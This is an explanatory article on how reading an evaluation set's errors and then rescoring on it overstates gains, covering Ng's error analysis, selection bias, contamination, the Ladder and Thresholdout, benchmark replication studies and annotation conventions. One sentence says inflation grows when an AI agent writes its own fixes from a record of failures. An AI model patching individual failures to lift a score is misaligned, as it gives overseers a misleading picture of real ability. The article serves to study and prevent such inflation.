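# Overfitting to a benchmark through its own error analysis, and the value of testing on an unseen dataset

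## Error analysis and the evaluation set it reads

Developers measure an AI system by running it on an evaluation set, a fixed collection of inputs with reference answers, and counting how often the output matches. To raise that score they often use error analysis, in which they read the items the system got wrong, sort them by cause, and decide what to change. If they then test the changed system on the same items they read, the new score tends to overstate how well the system will do on fresh inputs. Some of the improvement is usually real, and the rest is overfitting, a fit to the data at hand that does not carry over to other data.

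### Scores, gold labels and the three sets

Most reference answers come from people. In spam detection, a person marks each email in a collection as spam or not spam, and a program gets credit for every email on which it agrees with the person. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, call the human marks gold labels. Cohen, in lecture slides for a University of Edinburgh course, describes a gold standard as a record of the best human judgement about the right answer. That judgement can be wrong, and when an input has more than one defensible answer, the gold label depends on an annotation convention, a labelling rule that somebody chose. In both cases, the score still counts agreement with the labels.

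The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items the system gets right. It is misleading when most items have the same answer. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a million tweets, of which only 100 are about a certain pie company. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but never finds a relevant one. For such tasks evaluators prefer precision (the share of flagged items that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant items that are flagged), and often combine the two into F1 = 2PR/(P+R). Error analysis raises the same difficulty under all of these measures, so the examples here use accuracy.

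An evaluation set is useful mainly for estimating how a system will perform on other inputs. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the error rate on a dataset, which can be counted, from the error rate over the whole population of inputs the system might meet, which has to be estimated. The first is an unbiased estimate of the second only if whoever chose the system did so without any contact with the dataset.

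Developers keep three datasets because of this condition. Andrew Ng's practical guide for engineers, *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), defines each by its use. The learning algorithm runs on the training set. The developer uses the development set to tune parameters, select features and make every other decision about the system. The developer uses the test set only to score the result and bases no decisions on it, not even whether to go back to last week's version.

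A high score on the training set means little, since a program could store every training input with its label and look the answers up. A development set exposes this, but its score also drifts upwards because the developer keeps whatever happens to do well on it, so a separate test set is needed. This applies to more than the automatic tuning of numerical parameters. *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge teaching page, states that a project needs a development set whenever anyone might change anything after the first test, and that the test data should ideally be used only once.

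The source of the test items also matters. Ng describes a team that builds a cat detector from pictures on websites, using 70% of them for training and 30% for testing. The detector does well on both sets but poorly in a phone app, where users upload blurry, badly lit photographs. The team had not trained on the test set, but its pictures came from the same websites as the training data, so good results on it did not show that the detector would work in the app.

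### Ng's procedure

Suppose the cat detector is 90% accurate and sometimes mistakes dogs for cats. A colleague offers to integrate outside software that handles dogs better, which will take a month. Ng advises the team to first estimate the most this work could improve accuracy, by looking one by one at about 100 items from the development set that the system got wrong and counting the dogs.

If 5 of the 100 errors are dogs, then even a perfect solution to the dog problem removes only 5% of the errors. The error rate falls from 10% to 9.5%, and accuracy rises from 90% to at most 90.5%. If 50 of the 100 are dogs, accuracy could reach 95%. In general, with accuracy a and a category that makes up a share s of the errors, the ceiling is

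a + s(1 − a).

The fix reaches the ceiling only if it repairs every error in its category and breaks nothing elsewhere, so the real result will normally fall short. The share is also an estimate. Five dogs in a sample of 100 errors are compatible with a true share of about 2% to 11%. This hardly affects the decision, since fixing even 11% of the errors would raise accuracy to only 91.1%. By Ng's estimate, looking at 100 images at a minute each takes less than two hours, and it may save a month of wasted work.

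In practice the developer checks several ideas at once, with a spreadsheet that has a row for each misclassified image, a column for each suspected cause, and a column for comments. New columns appear along the way. After a dozen images it may turn out that many of the errors have an Instagram filter on them, which nobody had thought of. Ng's illustrative shares give these ceilings for a system that starts at 90%:

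| Category | Share of errors | Ceiling on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8% | 90.8% |
| Great cat (lions, panthers) | 43% | 94.3% |
| Blurry image | 61% | 96.1% |
| Wrong gold label | 6% | 90.6% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a blurry photograph of a lion counts in two rows, so the ceilings cannot be added together. A category with a high ceiling may also be very hard to fix, so the ceilings alone do not determine which category to work on first.

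The last row needs different treatment because the error is in the label rather than the system. At 90% accuracy, wrong labels account for 0.6 points of a 10-point error rate, and Ng would not insist on correcting them. At 98% accuracy, the same 0.6 points make up 30% of the remaining errors, and correcting them becomes worthwhile. However, rechecking only the labels that differ from the system's answers biases the score upwards. With 1,000 items and 98% accuracy, that means rechecking 20 labels and leaving the other 980, some of which may contain the same mistake as the system's answer and would still count as successes. Ng accepts this bias in product development but not in a research paper.

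Ng considers 10 errors very few to read, 20 enough for a rough sense of the main causes, 50 enough for a good sense and 100 enough for a very good one. A system with a 5% error rate makes 100 errors on a set of 2,000 items, but many evaluation sets are much smaller. On a set of 500 items the same system makes 25 errors, and a conscientious developer will read all of them.

Developers of applications built on large language models now do error analysis by reading traces, which are records of what the system did with a given request. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, recommend that a person who knows the subject write free-form notes on the traces, group the notes into kinds of failure, count each kind, and continue until new traces stop revealing anything new. They suggest a working pool of roughly 100, the same figure as Ng's. For agents, which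 work through a task in many steps, *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2*, a DeepLearning.AI letter, adds the question of which step most often does much worse than a human would. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, describes a tool that handles some of the bookkeeping by updating the list of failure types while a person annotates.

Husain and Shankar rank error analysis above every other activity in evaluation, with good reason. In *Should I stop writing prompts manually in favor of automated tools?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) point out that a tool that automatically rewrites a prompt to raise a score can reduce failures the score already counts, but cannot discover a kind of failure that nobody has thought to count. Developers can discover new kinds of failure by reading errors, so they should keep doing it. The difficulty lies in how they use the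 score afterwards.

### What a fix looks like

A fix is any change that a developer makes in response to the errors. Take a language model that sorts emails into urgent, normal and spam, and suppose the errors show that it keeps marking automated payment reminders as urgent where the gold label is normal. The developer has several options:

- Add a rule to the prompt: treat automated payment reminders as normal.
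- Put two or three such reminders into the prompt as examples, each with the right label.
- Write code that prepares the input, for instance by cutting out the "FINAL NOTICE" banner before the model reads the email.
- Post-process the output, so that any email from a no-reply address comes out as normal whatever the model answered.
- Collect a few hundred labelled reminders and train the model further on them.

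Only the last option changes the model. The others change the harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a fixed language model. Real systems combine these options. For example, *BT-APE* (2026), a method for sorting written requirements into classes, uses prompts that contain a fixed output format, class definitions refined by an automatic procedure and, in some variants, worked examples. Ng's cat team has similar choices, such as adding input features or a step that undoes Instagram filters.

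### When the same errors also measure the fixes

Suppose the developer has 1,000 emails with gold labels, and the system gets 900 right. The developer reads all 100 errors, writes a dozen fixes, and runs the system again. It now gets 940 right. The gain on a set is the score after the fixes minus the score before them, so the gain here is 4 percentage points. What gain should the developer expect on the next 1,000 emails?

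The 4 points guarantee little, because Ng's calculation sets a maximum for the gain but no minimum for how much of it carries over to other emails. The crudest possible fix would be code that stores the 100 failed emails with their gold labels and returns the stored label whenever one of them comes up. The score would rise to 100%, Ng's ceiling for all categories together, but the system would handle the next 1,000 emails exactly as before. No serious developer would write this code, but one could in good faith write a prompt rule so narrow that it covers only two of the 100 emails, which has the same effect on a smaller scale.

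The inflation also affects only the second score. The first, 90%, was a fair estimate because nobody had tuned the system on these emails. The second was measured after somebody had revised the system until it got more of these particular emails right, so any amount by which it exceeds the system's real ability is added in full to the measured gain.

The 1,000 emails became a development set when their errors began to guide the changes, though the developer may still call them a test set. Zhang and colleagues write that once information about a test set has leaked to the modeller, the set "can never be a true test set again" in the strictest sense, and they suggest demoting it to a validation set, another name for a development set. They call the resulting inflation adaptive overfitting, meaning that the score on a set rose partly because earlier results on it influenced later choices. Jurafsky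 and Martin call looking through test data for ideas "peeking" and expect it to make a system look better than it is, though they add that designers of language systems do need to look at data. They recommend looking only at the training portion and leaving a fixed test set alone.

Cohen warns in slides that several experiments on a test set are enough to make it an unreliable proxy for new data, even if the developer sees only scores. A score is one number per run, but error analysis shows the developer the full text of every failed item and the answer that would have counted as right. Ng recommends splitting a large development set into a part that people read and a part that they only score, and accordingly expects faster overfitting to the part they read.

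The 4 points may still reflect a real improvement, since the rule about payment reminders may work just as well on next month's emails. But the second run on the old emails can't distinguish that rule from one that fits only two emails.

### Contamination and overfitted weights

Contamination, in which evaluation items or their paraphrases or translations end up in a model's training data, also inflates scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual causes: web crawls that pick up the benchmark's files, blog posts and worked solutions that discuss its questions, fine-tuning data that resembles the benchmark, and deliberate inclusion.

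Qin, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four public base models, which have had no further training as assistants, for leaked benchmark items. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out other test items that were not in its input, including 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with the reference solutions. When Qin and colleagues marked every leaked item as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four to last. This correction is harsh because the model might have solved some of those items unaided, but recitation on this scale leaves little doubt that leakage inflated its score.

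The same probe would find nothing in the email example, because the model never trained on the 1,000 emails. A person read them and used what they learned to change the prompt and the code. Qin and colleagues use a separate word, "benchmaxxing", for tuning towards a benchmark without training on its test items, for instance by fitting its answer format or guessing what the grader rewards. Overfitting through error analysis is similar, except that the developer has seen the items. It can also become contamination if the developer copies the failed emails into the training data, or into the prompt as examples, which puts the answers in the model's input.

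Ordinary overfitting happens in the model's weights, the numbers that a learning algorithm adjusts during training. Ng's example is a classifier with 1% error on its training set and 11% on its development set, a gap that indicates overfitting. It can be reduced by training on more data or by regularisation, which limits how closely the weights can follow the training examples. Neither method corrects a prompt that somebody has fitted to a development set by hand. Ng's remedy for that is a fresh development set.

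A developer can overfit without using a learning algorithm. The course notes *Data, Annotation, Evaluation* (May, 2025) describe someone who looks at labelled data, writes code to produce the labels, checks which come out wrong, refines the code and repeats. The resulting code does well on the data that person looked at, but it may do so by exploiting an accident, such as every sentence with an even number of words happening to be positive. The refinements may also cause errors on items outside that data that the system used to get right, so its true performance can fall while its measured performance rises.

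Changing only the wording of a prompt can greatly change a language model's score. In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, a 2026 blog post, a researcher tested one fixed model, OpenAI's GPT 4.1, on 10 planning problems. The researcher reworded the prompt until the model solved 80% of them, then reworded it in the opposite direction until the model solved 30%. The prompt that reached 80% asks the model to imagine narrating a story in which each action unfolds. The prompt that reached 30% tells the model that it is an AI planner and should think through the process step by step.

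The post reports no score for either prompt on other problems, so readers can't tell how much of the 50-point gap would remain there. With only 10 problems, each one is worth 10 points. The model's weights stayed the same throughout. A reviewer who saw only the story prompt and its 80% score could not know how many other wordings the researcher had tried and discarded.

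## How chance and repeated scoring inflate a result

Chance alone could produce a 50-point gap like the one between the story prompt and the planner prompt. Suppose a researcher writes 20 prompt wordings, each of which solves any given planning problem with probability 0.55. On 10 problems, if the successes are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 83% on average and the worst about 26%. The two published prompts may still differ in real ability, but 10 problems are too few to tell. The effect is smaller on larger evaluation sets, but it still occurs, even if nobody reads the items.

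### The best of several candidates

Take an evaluation set of 1,000 items and a system that would get 80% of all possible inputs right. Its score depends partly on which 1,000 inputs ended up in the set. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a true accuracy p and n items, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which comes to about 1.3 percentage points here.

Now suppose the developer has 20 versions of the system, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, which is 2.4 points here. So the developer reports about 82.4% for a system that will get 80% of new items right. Each score is an unbiased estimate on its own, and the bias comes entirely from picking the highest. It grows slowly with the number of versions (1.5 points for the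 best of 5, 3.2 for the best of 100) and faster as the set shrinks. On 100 items, the best of 20 looks about 7.5 points better than it is.

These figures assume that the versions make independent errors. Twenty edits of the same prompt mostly succeed and fail on the same items, so an easy set raises all their scores together, and picking the top score benefits only from the luck they don't share. Two independent versions with 80% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of items. If that share is 92% instead, the expected excess halves to 1.2 points. The excess also shrinks when the versions differ in real ability, because the top-scoring version is then often the best one.

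AI agents add another source of chance, since the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 agent runs with three models and two harnesses. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded gave scores up to 24.9 points higher than counting it only if every attempt did. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), the best of four runs beat the mean of the four in all 76 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, as it must unless all four scores are equal. For one combination, the gap was 19.4 points. A developer who runs a changed system a few times and reports the best result includes this kind of gap in the reported gain.

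Small gains therefore take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. They calculated that detecting a real 2-point gain takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Halving the gain quadruples the runs needed because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of runs.

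### Re-running the failures

Error analysis leads naturally to another kind of selection. The developer collects the items the system failed, changes something, and runs those items again.

Suppose a system solves each of 100 items with probability 0.8 on each run. About 20 items fail on the first run. If the developer reruns those 20 without changing anything, the system solves about 16 of them. This is regression to the mean. Items picked for a bad result tend to do better the next time because the bad result was partly due to chance. A developer who added a useless prompt rule between the runs could accurately report that about 16 of the 20 failures went away after the change.

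The effect on the total score depends on whether the developer also reruns the other 80 items. If so, about 16 of them now fail and the score stays near 80%. If the developer instead keeps the old successes and adds the new ones, the score rises to 96%. For a success probability p on each item, this second method raises the expected score from p to 1 − (1 − p)².

All this assumes that every item is a gamble with the same odds. If the system always solves 80 of the items and never solves the other 20, a second run recovers nothing. Real agents lie between these extremes, and they differ a good deal:

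- *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares recorded benchmark results with repeated runs. On tasks with a recorded success, the repeats tended to score lower, and on tasks with a recorded failure, higher. Across all tasks the changes nearly cancelled, so the overall average hid the effect. Sonnet, an Anthropic model, solved 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 every time. A typical single run solved about 19%, so a developer who kept re-running the failures for five rounds and banked every success would report 28%.
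- *AgentLens* (2026) describes five identical runs of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, on 32 test points. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and varied on the other 16. Its overall quality index still had a standard deviation of less than one point on a 100-point scale. A steady total is therefore no evidence that individual items are steady.
- *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports a much more stable case. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 desktop-computer tasks five times. It fully solved 42 of them every time, two of them four times, and six never. Re-running the failures from any one of these runs would recover less than one task on average.

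A failure that disappears after a fix is good evidence that the fix worked if the agent is like the one in the last case, but weak evidence if it is like the other two. The developer can't tell from a single run which kind of agent they have.

### How large the error can get

Statisticians can put limits on the inflation from repeated scoring. Let n be the number of items and k the number of candidates scored on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the score of one candidate chosen without reference to the set differs from its true accuracy by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2ε²n). For k candidates fixed in advance, the probability that at least one is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for ε gives

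ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n)).

The error therefore grows like the square root of (log k)/n. With 1,000 items and 20 candidates, the limit is 5.8 points. With a million candidates it is still only 9.4 points, because k sits inside a logarithm. (The limit exceeds the 2.4 points above because it covers the worst error in 95% of cases, while 2.4 is an average.)

This calculation requires every candidate to be independent of the set. A developer who looks at the scores of the first five prompts before writing the sixth breaks that condition, and the error can then grow like the square root of k/n, with no logarithm. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on a competition in which the entrant submits guessed yes/no labels and sees only the accuracy:

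1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each item, submit the label that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance would predict, and a majority vote of the kept lists adds up these slight advantages. On 1,000 items, the best of 400 random lists would score about 55% and the majority vote about 64%, but the majority vote's true accuracy on any other data is 50%.

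Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, showed that such attacks get harder as the number of possible labels grows. Their best attack on ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, started from a good existing model and gained about 3 points from 5,000 scorings. They doubt that a well-meaning researcher would do anything similar by accident. That seems right, since the worst case requires recombining old submissions according to their scores.

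### Two ways to reveal less

If the trouble comes from what scores reveal, the keeper of the data can reveal less. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout, an algorithm they call Thresholdout. The analyst has full access to a training set, but can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm. For each candidate the analyst proposes, Thresholdout works as follows:

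1. It computes the candidate's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold (0.04 in the experiment, with some random noise added), it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

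Checking a candidate that has not overfitted therefore barely reduces how many more candidates the holdout can reliably test. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size.

Dwork and colleagues simulated what goes wrong without this protection. They generated 10,000 training rows and 10,000 holdout rows, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets. When the analyst used the holdout through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the truth. In a second test, with 20 attributes that did carry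 information, the analyst still found a good classifier. These experiments used looser parameters than the proof requires, so the evidence for protection here comes from the simulation rather than the theorem.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It publishes a new submission's score only if that score beats the best so far by more than a set margin, and otherwise it repeats the previous best. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the best score can improve only a limited number of times, so little information about the labels leaks. A practical version computes the margin from the data as s/√n, where n is the number of test items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item score difference between the new submission and the previous best. For two systems of similar accuracy that differ on 10% of 1,000 items, the margin is about 1 point.

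Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the published record is at most of the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n, however the entrants behave. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added randomness and improved the dependence on n from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4. For 1,000 items, these bounds are 0.10 and 0.06 before constants and logarithms, so the guarantee is of little use to a developer whose gain is 4 points. In simulations of the attack, however, the Ladder's scores had only a small bias, while the standard leaderboard's error grew quickly. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, and obtained nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had. That contest had shown little overfitting. They suggest this is partly because people who only check whether their latest version clearly beats their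 previous best are in effect running the Ladder by hand.

### Measurements on real benchmarks

Researchers have looked for this kind of inflation in heavily used benchmarks and mostly found little. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These drops alone don't show that a decade of tuning on the same images had inflated the original scores.

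Recht and colleagues argue that accuracy dropped on their new test sets probably because the new images were harder, not because models had been tuned on the old sets. Sampling error could also cause a drop, but with 10,000 new ImageNet images it is only about 1 point. If tuning were the cause, later models should have dropped more, since their designers had more earlier results to build on, but they dropped less. Each point of progress on the old set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the order of the models hardly changed. The researchers could also recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by choosing the easiest images from their pool of candidates.

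This evidence is indirect, because the old and new images differed. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided that problem by studying 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random, shows entrants their scores on one part during the contest, and ranks them on the other part at the end. The two scores agreed closely in most competitions, and even among the best entries the difference was typically under 1 point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had a non-random split or a very small test set, such as one with 400 public and 100 private items.

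The worst case does not materialise partly because of the overlap between candidates described above. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. When models get mostly the same images right, chance affects their scores in similar ways, so trying more of them adds less error. The size of the test set also helps. With 50,000 images, the ordinary calculation allows about 257,000 models, all fixed in advance, to be scored before the risk that any score is off by more than 1 percentage point exceeds 5%. Taking similarity into account makes that number about four times as large.

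In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) made the most direct measurement of how much a result is inflated by choosing hyperparameters on the test set, which textbooks forbid. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate. For each of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, they split the data afresh 30 times. For each split, they drew 30 random sets of hyperparameters and trained a model with each, making 36,000 models in all. They then compared the model that scored best on a validation set with the one that scored best on the test set. The inflation is the difference in test accuracy between these two models.

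| Benchmark | Test items (approx.) | Measured inflation (points) | Inflation if all 30 were equally good and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.5 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 1.8 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 2.7 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 3.7 |
| RTE (textual inference) | 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 4.2 |

The last column applies the best-of-20 arithmetic from the start of this section to 30 candidates, using each benchmark's average accuracy. The measured inflation was always positive but smaller than this estimate, as expected when candidates overlap and some are really better than others. It was generally smaller on larger test sets. For 35 of the 40 combinations, it was also smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs.

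The extra accuracy disappeared when Fregonara and colleagues tested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 new images that Recht and colleagues had collected. The models chosen by test-set accuracy averaged 86.12%, and those chosen by validation-set accuracy averaged 86.16%.

Tuning every model on test data instead of validation data barely changed the rankings. The order was identical on three benchmarks, and on the other two a single pair of adjacent models with nearly equal scores swapped places. The top model never changed. But the study covers only random search, where no set of hyperparameters depends on earlier scores, and Fregonara and colleagues note that people who adjust settings step by step might overfit more.

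### From seeing scores to seeing items

This reassurance may apply less to error analysis, where a developer can easily write a prompt rule to fix one misfiled email. The Kaggle entrants had the test inputs but not the labels, and the Delft search drew its settings at random. Researchers could look at the labelled images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they mostly changed architectures and training settings, which affect every image at once rather than one misclassified photograph.

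The limits that Feldman and colleagues proved hold even for an analyst who has all the test inputs, but they assume the analyst cannot see the labels, which error analysis reveals. A score on 1,000 emails can take 1,001 values, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information. Suppose a developer instead reads the 100 errors of the email sorter, which chooses among three labels. Learning which 100 of the 1,000 emails failed gives about 464 bits, and learning which of the two remaining labels was right for each gives another 100. The developer then knows the gold label of every email in the set.

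Dwork and colleagues showed that if b bits are enough to describe everything an analyst has learned from a dataset, the probability of a misleading result rises by a factor of at most 2^b. Combined with Hoeffding's inequality, for 1,000 items at 95% confidence, this allows an error of about 7 percentage points for 10 bits and about 44 for 564 bits. Reading the errors once removes nearly all the protection this guarantee provides.

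The crude fix from the email example, a lookup table of the 100 failed emails and their labels, is the extreme case, because its entire 10-point gain is inflation. A rule that estimates inflation from the number of scorings doesn't apply here, because the developer built the table from the labels and not from the scores. The developer has scored the system only twice, so that rule would limit the inflation to about 4.5 points, the square root of 2/1,000.

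In the Delft experiments, Fregonara and colleagues also trained models directly on the test items and labels, and these models scored between 98.9% and 100% on every benchmark. Choosing among 30 models by their test scores raised the result by at most 9.6% of the gap between the unbiased accuracy and that ceiling. Error analysis inflates scores by an amount between these two. The inflation stays near the lower end when a developer writes general rules and moves towards the upper end when the developer patches individual failures. It can also move towards the upper end when an AI agent writes its own fixes from a record of failures.

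The finding about rankings applies even less to error analysis. Rankings held up in the Delft study because every model got the same treatment. When the researchers tuned one model at a time on the test set and left its rivals tuned on validation data, 18 of the 40 models moved up the ranking. Error analysis is normally one-sided in the same way. Developers read their own system's errors, improve it, and compare it with its earlier version or with a competitor that nobody has tuned on those items.

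*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) gives a limit on inflation that holds even for a developer who has read the whole test set. The limit depends on the length of the shortest description from which an expert who knows nothing about the test set could rebuild the system. If that description takes k bits and the test set has n examples, the inflation is at most of the order of √(k/n), because only 2^k systems have descriptions that short and it is unlikely that any of them scores far above its true performance. Since this covers every such system, it doesn't matter how the developer found the description.

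Arora and Zhang count English at roughly one bit per character, so the rule "treat automated payment reminders as normal" is worth about 43 bits. The lookup table has to store at least a short fingerprint and a label for each email. At 20 bits per fingerprint, that comes to more than 2,000 bits, and their formula then allows a true error rate of about 75% despite a perfect score. The formula is also loose for short rules. If the system scored 94% on the 1,000 emails after only the payment rule was added, the formula would still allow a true error rate of about 17%, so it can't confirm a gain of 4 points. The formula does explain why the length of a fix matters. A 43-character rule is too short to encode the answers to individual emails, but a prompt with a dozen narrow rules, each with its own exceptions, may be long enough to encode quite a few.

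## What a fix derived from errors may have learned

Narrow rules that store the answers to particular emails are not the only fixes that fail on new data. A short, general rule can work on thousands of emails and still fail on somebody else's. Suppose the developer of the email sorter reads the 100 errors and adds three rules to the prompt:

- An email that pretends to come from a bank and asks for a password is spam.
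- A newsletter is spam, even if the recipient signed up for it.
- An email that mentions the Hartwell contract is urgent.

All three rules raise the score on the 1,000 emails. The bank rule should help on anyone's email. The newsletter rule should help on any emails that the same people labelled, but another team could reasonably decide that a newsletter somebody asked for is normal, and the rule would lower the score on that team's labels. The Hartwell rule may fix one or two emails and help with no others.

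### Three parts of a gain

Some of any gain may be luck, as when a developer keeps the best of several versions. The rest has three parts. The transferable gain persists on other data for the same task, whatever the labelling convention. The convention-specific gain comes from matching one dataset's annotation conventions. The item-specific gain comes from handling particular items in the set the developer read.

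A developer can classify a fix's gain by imagining how the fix would do on new items from the same source, labelled by the same people. If it wouldn't help there, the gain was item-specific. If it would, the developer can then imagine that a different team had labelled those new items under different but reasonable rules. The gain is transferable if it survives this change too, and convention-specific if it disappears or turns into a loss.

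These are parts of a gain rather than kinds of rule, so a single rule can contribute to more than one. Suppose the Hartwell rule is correct and fixes one email in the set of 1,000, but over a year only one email in 10,000 is about the contract. The rule gained 0.1 points on the evaluation set and will gain 0.01 points afterwards, so nine tenths of its gain was item-specific. The rule does no harm, but it looks ten times as useful as it is, because the developer would not have written it if that email had not been in the set.

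The earlier rule that payment reminders are normal is also hard to classify. It should work on next month's emails if the same people label them. But other labelers could reasonably call a final notice urgent, so part of the rule's gain probably depends on these labelers' conventions.

### What counts as an annotation convention

An annotation convention is a labelling rule for cases where someone who understands the task could defend more than one answer. The dataset's labels must follow the rule consistently, but nobody needs to have written it down.

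Named entity recognition systems mark the names of people, places and organisations in a text, but annotation guidelines disagree on whether a title such as "Mr." is part of a name. The *Named Entity Task Definition* (1995) for MUC-6, an evaluation of systems that extract information from text, states that titles "are *not* considered part of a person name", so annotators mark only "Harry Schearer" in "Mr. Harry Schearer". *Annotation Guidelines for Corpus Novelties* (Amalvy and Labatut, 2024), written for labelling novels, states "We annotate honorific titles as part of CHR entities", where CHR is the tag for characters, so annotators mark the whole of "Mr. Weston" in Jane Austen's *Emma*.

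Amalvy and Labatut's reason is that they want to map which characters in a novel are connected, and a title can show a character's gender or tell two characters apart. In Balzac, "Madame Guillaume Grandet" is Guillaume's wife, and without "Madame" a reader would think the name meant her husband.

Other guidelines take other positions:

- Ehrmann, Watter and colleagues (2019), in *Impresso Named Entity Annotation Guidelines*, written for historical newspapers, include the title and the person's job as well. In a phrase about a Dr. Duboc, former head of department at a Paris hospital, the span runs from "Dr." to the name of the hospital.
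- Maekawa (2018) puts "Queen" and "Sir" inside the name but leaves "Mr." and "Dr." outside.
- *The definition of named entities* describes guidelines from the Linguistic Data Consortium, a body that distributes language data, under which annotators tag "Vice President" as a separate title next to the person "John Smith".

None of these is a mistake, but the choice has a large effect on scores, because the usual scoring gives no credit for a name that has an extra or missing word. Suppose a text has 100 names, 30 of them with a title, and a system finds every name but always omits the title. It scores an F1 of 1.00 under the MUC-6 rule and 0.70 under Amalvy and Labatut's. A one-line fix that adds titles swaps the two scores. CoNLL-2003, one of the most widely used benchmarks for this task, follows the MUC conventions, according to *CrossWeigh* (2019), so a developer who studies a system's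 errors on it will learn to leave out "Mr.".

The title rule also shows that one fix can fall into more than one of the three parts. Suppose a developer writes: "A capitalised word after 'Dr.' is a person's name, and 'Dr.' is part of it." The first half helps the system find names that it used to miss, which is useful under any convention. The second half is useful only where annotators include titles. MUC-6 excludes them, so the system would find the extra names there but get no credit for them. Calling a gain convention-specific only predicts where it will carry over, and such a gain can still be useful. Anyone who builds character maps from novels, for example, needs the titles.

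Grammar correction has two well-known conventions, minimal-edit correction and fluency correction. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) defines minimal-edit correction as repairing only what is "clearly erroneous", without trying to make the text more fluent. The annotators of *JFLEG* (2017), a collection of corrected sentences, had to make each sentence "sound natural and fluent to a native speaker". For example, a learner might write "I am living here since five years and I like very much the city." A minimal-edit annotator might correct this to "I have been living here for five years and I like the city very much." A JFLEG annotator could write "I've lived here for five years and I love the city." A quarter of JFLEG's corrections contain at least one such fluency edit.

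A system that rewrites too much scores lower on a minimal-edit benchmark. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) compares two results on one such test set, BEA-2019, using F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to make minimal edits, scored 64.91. Gemma 2, a much smaller model, scored 78.70 after fine-tuning on a schedule that gradually raised the share of sentences needing no change. Part of the 13.79-point gap probably reflects how well each model predicts when this dataset's annotators would leave a sentence alone, rather than how well it handles English grammar.

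Database queries also follow conventions that few people write down. A text-to-SQL system turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Evaluators run the query and compare its result with the result of a gold query. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) discusses a question about which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The gold query returns the driver's ID number rather than the name, though the question doesn't mention an ID. For seven questions in another benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow, the gold queries strip quotation marks from the output, so a system that leaves them in fails. A developer who reads these failures will add a rule about quotation marks, which will raise the score on Spider 2.0-Snow but probably not on other benchmarks.

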